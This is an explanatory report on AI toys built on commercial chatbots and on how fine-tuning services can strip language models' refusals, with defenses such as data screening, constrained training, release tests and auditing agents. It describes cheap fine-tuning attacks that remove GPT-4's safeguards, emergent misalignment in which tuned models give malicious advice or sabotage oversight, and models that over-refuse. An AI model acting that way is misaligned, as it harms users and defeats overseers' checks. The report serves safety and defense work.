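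It is less clear which model the bear was using. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's website. Despite the headline, OpenAI had not confirmed that it had lifted the suspension. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore reported that FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 in 2026, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

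FoloToy may have made a false claim. Landymore also suggests that the company could have opened an account under another name or used one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models. It could also have gained access through a reseller or a cloud host, though there is no public evidence for either.

OpenAI could probably have found out by buying a Kumma, selecting GPT-5.1, saying an unusual sentence to the toy, and searching the company's recent traffic for that sentence. A match would identify the account behind the toy. If there were no match, the request might have gone through an account whose data OpenAI doesn't store, through Microsoft's cloud, or to a different model. Any provider that suspends a downstream developer should run a similar test a few weeks later, because closing an account doesn't prove that the product has lost access.

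### Where a contract replaces a control

When PIRG asked OpenAI about toys, the company pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe", as well as its tools for detecting harmful content and its own monitoring. Murray and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether toymakers had to use the tools. If the tools were optional, they protected children only when a toymaker turned them on, and the main protection was the toymaker's promise to follow the policies.

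PIRG later tested how much the providers asked before accepting such a promise. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on each of the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time.

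The test ended with a prototype, so a provider might still have noticed a real toy once thousands of children were talking to it. OpenAI told PIRG, a consumer group, that it runs classifiers to help keep its services from harming minors and takes action against developers who break its rules. But in Kumma's case, it acted only after PIRG had published its findings.

Google's terms are stricter because they forbid developers to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five AI toys online that were described as using Gemini models. Some of these descriptions could be false, but Google could check them with the same unusual-sentence test.

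Providers could, with little effort, replace part of the promise with a technical control. They could ask every new developer who the product is for and apply a stricter filter to the API keys of those who answer "children". A developer could lie, but the false statement would then justify closing its account. RJ Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's reports, told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who wants to make a product for children.

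Sometimes no one can find the other party to the contract. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a BBC test in which a plush toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. The message may have been a safeguard that responded to the wrong subject. Nobody could find out who made the toy, so no one could ask the maker to fix it. A model provider can't suspend the company either, unless the provider recognizes the toy in its traffic.

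A retailer can still stop selling such a toy without knowing which model is inside. In December 2026, Amazon began pulling many AI toys from its store and introduced safety checks for future ones (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*). But a retailer has no control over toys that people have already bought, or over those that companies sell from their own websites, as FoloToy did with Kumma.

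### Who should be responsible for a downstream product

The argument for making downstream developers responsible is that they know their users. An explanation of a sexual practice can be fine for an adult but wrong for a five-year-old, and OpenAI may have no way to tell whether a message came from a child, a novelist or a doctor. FoloToy knew its teddy bear was for children. Its quick improvement after PIRG's report also suggests that even a small company can do much better when it tries.

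The main reply is that many of these companies can't test or monitor a frontier model well enough. Kumma's worst failures appeared in long conversations, which are slow to test. A toymaker would need to run about 3,000 hour-long conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 goes badly wrong, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. One person working 40 hours a week would need almost a year and a half, and would have to start again for each model on the menu and after each major update. Software can simulate the child and judge the answers much faster, but a small toymaker may not know how to build such a test or whether to trust it.

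After more recent tests, Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews media and technology for families, concluded that AI toys pose "unacceptable risks for young children" and don't work reliably. A toymaker that finds a fault can change its own instructions and filters, but it can't retrain OpenAI's model.

The reply is stronger for some harms than for others. Instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous whoever receives them, so the model's developer can block them without knowing anything about the product, and should not leave this to a toymaker. For content that is harmful only to certain people, the downstream developer has to supply information about its users and design the product accordingly. But the provider has far more capacity to build tests. It could offer toymakers a set of long simulated conversations with children and require a passing result before raising their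 usage limits beyond what a prototype needs.

Cross objects that AI companies that haven't released a child-safe chatbot of their own let "anyone with a credit card" build one with the same technology. This is a good argument against leaving the whole duty to downstream developers, though a toymaker that asks for a child's age and limits the topics may know more about making a safe toy than OpenAI does. A required test would let such a company prove it, but would do nothing about a company like the dating app studio, which knew its users well and used that knowledge against them. The provider then has to detect the deception itself or rely on reports from app stores, other AI companies and users.

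## What fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

Fine-tuning lets a customer change the model itself, whereas a company that builds on an API can change only what surrounds the model, such as its instructions and filters. The customer uploads training data, and the provider trains a private version of the model on its own servers. Businesses use fine-tuning to teach a model a specialized task or a house style.

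Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes three methods, and OpenAI lists the same three in its API reference. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests with the answers the model should give, and the model learns to imitate those answers. In direct preference optimization, each request comes with a preferred answer and a non-preferred one, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader can be another model, and Microsoft (2026) offers the GPT-4.1 models for this.

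With supervised fine-tuning, the provider can read the desired answers before training starts. But with reinforcement fine-tuning, those answers don't exist yet, so a harmful goal may be visible only in the requests and the grader's instructions.

One training job can also produce several models. On Microsoft Foundry, the customer can deploy any of the last three checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. The customer can also fine-tune a tuned OpenAI model again. A tester who checks only the final version could miss one that refuses less.

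### Which hosted models customers can still tune

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, listed the models that the main developers let customers tune. The OpenAI entries are now out of date. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never tuned a model. On July 2, it excluded organizations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and customers' tuned versions of them, for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

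In May 2026, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a private preview to "gated" general availability (Microsoft, 2026), which presumably means customers still need approval.

| Where | Models customers can tune | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised | Active existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, preference | Generally available |
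| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o mini | Supervised | Generally available |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Gated since May 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Flash and Flash-Lite in versions 2.0 and 2.5 | Supervised | As of November 2025 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | As of November 2025 |

Microsoft's documentation also lists o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, so customers may still be able to fine-tune a model on a cloud host after the developer has removed it from its own API. The Google and Amazon rows may have changed since 2025.

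None of these is its developer's newest model, which limits the danger somewhat, because removing an older model's refusals exposes only what that model can do. But after new training jobs end, OpenAI will keep running the models customers have already fine-tuned until it retires their base models, so they belong in the inventory well after January 2027. And when a developer has released a model's weights, as Meta has with Llama, anyone can fine-tune it without a provider controlling the process.

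### Why further training can weaken refusals

In supervised fine-tuning, the computer looks for a change to the weights that makes the customer's example answers more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as

minimize over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ), for i = 1 to m

θ stands for the original model's weights and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. Each of the m examples has a system prompt sᵢ, a user message uᵢ and a desired answer aᵢ, and p is the probability that the changed model would write that answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of p, which is near zero when the answer is almost certain and large when the answer is very unlikely.

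The sum covers only the customer's examples. If those are all about invoices, the loss doesn't rise when the model becomes more willing to explain how to make a poison. Refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, so an update that improves its handling of invoices can weaken its refusals, and nothing in the objective restores them. The other two methods have the same gap unless the customer's preferences or grader happen to reward refusals.

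If the examples are harmful, the training pushes directly against refusal, and it pushes hardest on the opening words. The loss for a whole answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens:

−log p(a | s, u) = Σₜ −log p(aₜ | s, u, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

If a model refuses a certain question 99.9% of the time, the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of at most 0.001, which gives a loss of at least 6.9. A later token in that answer, given the tokens before it, might have a probability of 0.5 and a loss of only 0.7. Training reduces the largest losses fastest, so the start of the answer changes first.

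Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples and tested it on 330 harmful instructions. Before fine-tuning, 1.5% of its answers were harmful. The share rose to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer far more than those of later tokens.

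Changing the opening of an answer can have such a large effect because the original refusal training may have changed little else. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base version of the model, which has no refusal training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. So training that teaches a model little more than how to start a refusal can make it look safe.

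Ordinary training methods rarely teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model produces, and once those reliably begin with a refusal, the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Attacks that prefill the start of the model's answer exploit the same weakness.

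These measurements come from small models of 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes refusal training in current models as shallow, but relies on the 2024 work for this claim. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects several other explanations. Refusal may depend on a small fraction of the model's neurons, or on a single direction in its internal activations. A model may also tend to drift back towards the patterns of its original training, which used far more text than its safety training. These explanations are compatible, and each would explain how a small update can undo extensive safety work.

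### Removing refusals on purpose

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that customers could weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through a commercial service. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own computers. They then tested both models with 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data, spread across 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

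| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and clearly changed how often it refused. Microsoft tells customers that ten examples, the minimum for a job, aren't enough to noticeably influence a model's responses, which may be true of learning a new task. Another set of ten examples, with no openly harmful content, raised the model's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

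As far as the team knew, none of this set off OpenAI's checks on training data. The team reported the results to OpenAI before publication. The scores measure whether an answer broke the rules, not whether its instructions would have worked. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also much weaker than the models customers can fine-tune today.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, as part of a red-teaming effort with the company. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on human ratings that had taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests.) They used 340 examples, with harmful answers written by a weaker model, and estimated the total cost at under $245. The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to four of 59 test prompts (6.8%), and the fine-tuned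 version gave them to 56 (94.9%).

The tuned model kept most of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its scores on other benchmarks also changed little. This matters because the weaker model's poor answers could have made GPT-4 worse, leaving an attacker with a compliant but less useful model.

The success rate also depended on how closely a question resembled the training data. On 16 harder prompts, the tuned model answered ten and refused six, but the team got answers to those six through longer conversations. Some of these concerned weapons, but the team judged only the text of the answers, not whether anyone could have followed them successfully. General benchmarks can't show that either. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that fine-tuning reduced the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions more than another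 method of removing refusals did. Assessors therefore have to measure a tuned model's willingness to help and its dangerous knowledge separately.

After the GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts out of training data, although the researchers' examples still passed the filter when they wrote the paper. OpenAI has since scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for shutdown. The two founding results are therefore evidence about how refusals work, but they don't measure any current service. They also predate Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons, and similar classifiers might have stopped some of the harmful answers.

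Newer models haven't become resistant. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defense, reports that harmful training pushed the attack success rate above 70% for a small Gemma 2 model from Google and to between 72% and 79% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters failed in the same way, so its greater ability did not protect it. Researchers who propose a defense have a reason to choose conditions in which unprotected models do badly, but these results agree with the earlier ones. Because these are open models, the tests cover only trained refusal, not a provider's classifiers or account checks.

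*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that the tested models' safety scores fell by an average of more than 60% after training on data without harmful content. The tests included three closed, hosted models.

### Losing refusals by accident

The two lower rows of the table above are in some ways more worrying, because the customer did nothing wrong. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday requests and answers. A single pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate almost sixfold. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened the most. Qi and colleagues also found that, in Llama, larger changes per update and smaller batches of examples generally weakened the safeguards more.

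These rates are still far below those after harmful training, so someone who wants a reliably compliant model would do better with a deliberate attack. Accidental loss of safeguards mainly endangers the customer's own users, such as students whose tutoring app no longer declines requests that the original model would have declined. It also gives outsiders a weaker surface that its owner believes is safe.

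Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how repeatable the effect is. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, ran each combination five times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine chance events such as the order of examples), and tested the results with 440 unsafe requests. Every combination made the model fulfill substantially more of them. However, after four passes through Dolly, the share that the Llama model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across the five runs, a difference of about 40 requests. A customer who trains and tests only once could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

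The same team also tested whether the training process itself causes the loss. They kept the questions from the two datasets but replaced the answers with Llama-3.2-1B's own, then trained the model on them. Its refusals weakened much less, and one pass through the rewritten Dolly data strengthened them slightly. The loss therefore seems to come mostly from the new content or format, which is consistent with forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which also treats the loss as forgetting, found that harmless data on school mathematics, the sentiment of short texts and code all made LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B easier to attack.

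Counts of refusals can overstate the damage to a weak model that complies with requests but produces little harmful content. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use against a relative, the tuned Mistral model wrote real abuse, while the tuned Llama model produced a harmless remark about the economy. The Llama response still counted as a failure to refuse.

Their most interesting result for a hosted service was that GPT-4o mini's harmfulness score went down after they tuned it through OpenAI's interface on the same two datasets. The team saw a safety evaluation mentioned in the training log and concluded that OpenAI had probably added safeguards, but they couldn't tell whether these acted during training or when the finished model answered. OpenAI also flagged their account for generating political campaign text, almost certainly because of the test questions.

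GPT-3.5 Turbo had become more harmful after training on Alpaca and Dolly two years earlier, but this result came from a different model and a different test, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI fixed the problem. Because the training data was harmless, the result also doesn't show how the service would have handled a customer who was trying to remove the model's refusals.

Recent evidence suggests that tuning does not always make a model more compliant. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared publicly available tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models with the originals on safety, cybersecurity, general ability and avoiding excessive refusals. Most got worse overall, but the paper describes this as "not a uniform safety collapse". The largest average loss was in general ability, by more than nine percentage points in both families. The Qwen versions also scored about 20 points worse on avoiding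 excessive refusals, while the Llama versions improved slightly. A customer can therefore end up with a model that refuses too much, and only a test of that particular model will show whether it refuses too much or too little.

### Broad misbehavior after narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the apparent intent behind the answers seems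 to matter.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on other subjects also produced it. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other fields, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than training on absurd ones, and training on correct answers had none.

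This is a different effect from losing refusals. When the team repeated the supervised training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became misaligned to a similar degree, even though it had few refusals to lose.

Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini became increasingly misaligned when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers, although it received only a score for each answer. A badly designed grader in a reinforcement fine-tuning service could therefore cause the problem even if the customer's data contained no bad examples.

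The leading explanation is that the model already contains patterns for playing many characters, and the training strengthens the wrong ones. If an assistant keeps giving people bad advice, the character that best fits is one who doesn't care about them or wants to hurt them. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that grew stronger after training on bad answers, and found one they called a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the tuned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a set of similar patterns during training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero.

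These interventions are good evidence that the patterns help cause the behavior, but they don't establish that the tuned model has one consistent character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the explanation doesn't predict how coherent the character will be, or whether that character accounts for everything the model does.

The effect also has limits that matter for ordinary customers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on human-written web documents about villains, domination and similar themes did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Wang and colleagues likewise saw the effect with natural human data only when the original model was already slightly misaligned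 or the tuned one had become somewhat incoherent. When they trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own staff's emails is therefore probably at lower risk than one that uses thousands of unchecked answers written by another model. Microsoft offers a tool for generating synthetic training data. Such data seems to be safe if it is accurate, since the correct answers in the OpenAI experiments were also synthetic.

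The damage may be easy to repair once someone notices it. In the OpenAI experiments, further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But the measured rate of misalignment depends strongly on which questions researchers ask, so finding none on one set of questions is only moderate evidence that the problem is gone.

This evidence does not show that emergent misalignment would help someone make a weapon. The experiments measured malicious or unethical answers, not dangerous expertise, and a model that gives bad advice is of little use to someone who wants that expertise. The risk is again mostly to the customer's users. Safeguards against misuse may also miss emergent misalignment, because a classifier for biological weapons isn't designed to block a suggestion to rob a bank.

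The block rate will also miss this misbehavior, because that test uses harmful requests and the misbehavior appears in answers to innocent ones. A tester also needs a set of harmless, open-ended questions, large enough to catch infrequent misbehavior. If 5% of a tuned model's answers are malicious, 44 independent answers give about a 90% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.9). If only 1% are malicious, the chance falls to about 36%, and the tester would need around 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one.

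## Running a fine-tuning service without losing the safeguards

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers trains and hosts them itself, so it can protect the safeguards at every stage. It can limit who tunes which model, screen the training data, constrain the training, test the result, check the tuned model's answers with a blocking classifier and monitor how people use it. None of this stops someone who tunes an open model on their own computer. Researchers have tried to make open weights resist retraining, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav found that published defenses of this kind failed simple tests (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, 2026).

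### Choosing the models and the customers

The most dependable control is to keep the most capable models out of the fine-tuning service, which limits what anyone can gain by removing refusals. But honest customers then can't fine-tune a newer model that might do their task better. This control also does little against harms that don't need a capable model, such as abusive messages or simple scams.

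OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and the models it lets customers tune are now old. It doesn't give a reason for the closure, which may have nothing to do with safety. In October 2026 it scheduled GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions for shutdown on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last new tuning jobs. Customers' tuned versions will stop on the same day. But OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so whoever keeps the inventory should check that the tuned models have stopped responding before deleting their entries.

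A provider can also limit tuning to customers it has vetted, as Microsoft may be doing with its gated access to GPT-5. Vetting can stop people who have no credible identity or purpose, but it delays everyone else and may exclude small companies with little track record. It also fails when an attacker steals an approved account or works for an approved customer.

OpenAI's rule of admitting only active existing customers is a poor substitute for vetting, because past use reveals nothing about their intentions.

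### Screening the training data

Screening software reads the customer's file before training and rejects it if it contains too much harmful content. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company screens both the training file and the test file when the customer starts a job, and the customer can immediately reuse a file that has passed. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (November 2025 version) describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data exceeds a set severity level, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused it to fail.

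Screening training data catches openly harmful examples before anyone spends money on training. It also helps careless customers, such as a company that uploads years of customer service chats without removing the abusive ones. But according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, checks on single examples have proved insufficient. Screening also can't prevent accidental damage, because Fraser and colleagues, among others, found that harmless data weakens refusals too, and such data contains nothing to reject.

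In reinforcement fine-tuning, the training file can include reference answers, but the model learns to write whatever the grader scores highly. The provider should therefore screen the grader's instructions as well as the data, because a grader that rewards harmful answers can train the model to give them even when the questions look harmless.

Honest customers complain about unexplained rejections. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user reported that OpenAI had blocked a training file although its public moderation tool flagged none of the examples. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user complained that a dataset could pass and then fail a month later. Nobody has verified these reports, and a mismatch with the public tool doesn't prove a mistake. The first user quoted a rejection message that cites "too many examples"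 that break the rules, or an attempt to create a model that would break them, so OpenAI seems to judge the file as a whole. A fuller explanation would help honest customers fix their data, but it would also help attackers get past the checks.

### Constraining the training

A provider that can't tell good data from bad can still limit what any data does to the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts these defenses by whether they act before, during or after the customer's training.

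Before tuning, the provider can harden the original model once for all customers. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) proposes a way to do this that needs neither access to customers' data nor extra computation when the model answers. Such a method would suit a bank that doesn't want anyone reading its training file. After tuning, the provider can try to repair the model, for example by removing the parameters that seem most responsible for harmful answers.

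During tuning, the provider can mix in its own examples of requests that the model should refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals partly because the customer's data gives the model no reason to keep them. The mixed objective adds one:

total loss = loss on the customer's examples + λ × loss on the safety examples

The constant λ sets how much the refusals count. If it is too low, the customer's data outweighs them, and if it is too high, the model learns the customer's task poorly or starts refusing harmless requests. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) objects that one method of this type needs large, carefully chosen datasets and a lot of computation.

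Such defenses also differ in the attacker they assume. *Antibody* (2026) assumes that the customer's file mixes harmless and harmful examples. The defense in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) is designed for files that may be entirely harmful. It combines the customer's training with the provider's own safety questions and a standard refusal, and it doesn't depend on finding the bad examples. A provider should plan for entirely harmful files, because a hostile customer can upload one and screening may miss it.

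### Protecting the first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where refusals begin. They proposed a defense that limits how much the customer's data can change those tokens but lets it change the rest of the answer freely.

For each token in an example answer, let r be the probability that the model now gives to that token, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. Training starts with r = 1, and r grows as the model learns the example. The defense replaces the usual loss with

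loss = Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log(1 + rₜ^(−βₜ))

The sum runs over the positions t in the answer, and βₜ sets how strictly the defense restricts change at each position. Differentiating the loss shows how hard training still pushes on a token, compared with ordinary fine-tuning:

strength of push = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

When training starts, r = 1 and the push has a strength of 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, the push weakens, and a larger β makes it weaken faster. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely, the push falls to about 48% of its ordinary strength for the first token, 2% for the second to fifth, and 89% for the rest.

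The team tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test instructions before tuning. Training on 100 harmful examples raised this to 88.9% with the ordinary method and to 4.6% with the restricted one. They also tried harmless tasks, where the question was how much useful learning the restriction would prevent:

| Training task | Harmful answers, ordinary → restricted | Task score, ordinary → restricted | Task score before tuning |
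|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing dialogues | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 | 25.5 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 | 14.9 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 | 25.5 |

The restriction barely reduces performance on summaries and database queries. In mathematics, it removes about a quarter of the improvement from fine-tuning and makes the model slightly safer. A provider could offer a looser setting for tasks like mathematics if it tests the finished model.

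These results are for one small model from 2023, so they don't establish that the defense would work on a frontier model or against someone who knows about it. The push also weakens but never reaches zero, so very long training might still overcome the defense. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defenses collapse under persistent fine-tuning.

Repeated jobs could cause a similar problem, since OpenAI lets customers tune a model that they have already tuned. If the provider measured r against the previous tuned version, it would miss the changes from earlier jobs, and small permitted changes could add up to a large one. The provider should always measure r against its own original model.

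The fine-tuning guides from OpenAI and Microsoft describe checks before and after training but no restriction of this kind, so customers can't tell whether either company uses one.

### Testing the tuned model before release

Testing the finished model can catch damage from any cause, including harmless data and a badly designed grader. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test in 13 categories, each with a preset threshold. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed.

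Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and looks for the same four kinds of harm it checks for in the training data. Customers can't change the thresholds, and loosening their own content filters doesn't affect the test. Amazon gives less detail. According to the June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated tests can fail a tuning job if the model's responses conflict with the model developer's terms.

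| Provider | Check before training | Check before deployment | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and test files | 13 categories | OpenAI blocks the model |
| Microsoft | Training data, four categories | Simulated conversations, four categories | The job fails or the customer can't deploy the model; no charge |
| Amazon | None described | Automated tests of responses | The job fails; the customer may have to pay |

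Google is harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute noted in November 2025 that Gemini tuning had safety mitigations, but didn't describe them. Anyone responsible for a tuned Gemini model should ask Google whether a failed test can stop the model's deployment. They should also test the model with the settings they will use. Google Cloud suggests turning off thinking in tuned models or setting it to the lowest level, and a model that doesn't reason first may respond differently to a harmful request.

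Neither OpenAI's 13 categories nor Microsoft's four include one specifically for biological, chemical or cyber weapons. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers instructions for illegal acts, so it may include some questions about weapons, but a model could fail all of those and still pass the category. This matters less for GPT-4.1 than it would for a frontier model. A provider that let customers tune a more dangerous model would need a separate weapons test with its own threshold.

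A customer's model can also pass a threshold test by luck. Suppose a tuned model gives harmful answers 12% of the time, and the provider asks 100 questions and allows up to ten failures. The model has about a one in three chance of passing. If the customer can train three similar models and test each one, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 100 failures, a single model's chance falls to about 3%. The provider can run a longer test whenever a score is close to the threshold, or count similar jobs from one customer together.

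Every version a customer can use needs its own test. When a customer pauses a reinforcement job, OpenAI screens the saved model for safety before anyone can use it, and Microsoft also evaluates paused models before use. Microsoft lets customers copy a tuned model to another region and tune it further there. A copy that has changed should be tested again, even if the original passed.

For honest customers, the main problem is uncertainty. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user on OpenAI's forum reported that a model had failed although an earlier one, trained on the same dataset with the same settings, had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to fix this. If so, the test was faulty. A provider that changes its tests should rerun them on some older models to check whether the pass rate has changed for no good reason.

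### Automated audits and the base-rate problem

An auditor can combine data screening with release tests, using what it finds in the training data to decide what to ask the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler et al., 2025) describes an AI agent that does this. The agent reads the training data, questions the model before and after tuning, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. Because it bases its questions on what it has found so far, it can find problems that a fixed list of questions would miss, including some cases where the attacker disguised the purpose of the training data.

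The agent caught 50% of hostile jobs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It did better than the other detectors the team compared it with, but the team acknowledged that attackers could still often evade it and that the audits cost too much. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The team ran more than 1,400 audits, but only five of the tuned models were harmless, and a real service would receive thousands of different datasets. Companies in medicine, security or chemistry might set off more false alarms than the average customer.

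Even if both rates hold, most of the alarms will be false. Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are hostile:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile jobs | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Honest jobs | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All jobs | about 105 | about 9,895 | 10,000 |

Only about one flagged job in 21 is hostile. In general, if h is the share of jobs that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

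P(hostile | flagged) = d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

The probability that a flagged job is hostile is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.00999), or about 4.8%. The agent's flags are useful, because a flagged job is almost 50 times as likely to be hostile as a random one. But a provider that banned every flagged customer would ban about 20 honest ones for each attacker.

So a person has to review the flagged jobs. If each review takes two hours, all 105 take 210 hours, or a little over five weeks of full-time work for one person. A company with 10,000 tuning customers can afford that. A harder problem is that reviewers become less attentive when nearly every alarm is false, and a reviewer who approved everything would still be right 95% of the time. The provider can add a few hostile jobs of its own to the queue, without telling the reviewers which ones, and measure how many they catch.

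During the review, the provider can hold back the tuned model and ask the customer about its purpose. A legitimate company loses a day or two and has to explain its work. This burden is reasonable for a model with dangerous abilities, but probably not for one that sorts invoices, so the provider could let low-risk models run under closer monitoring in the meantime.

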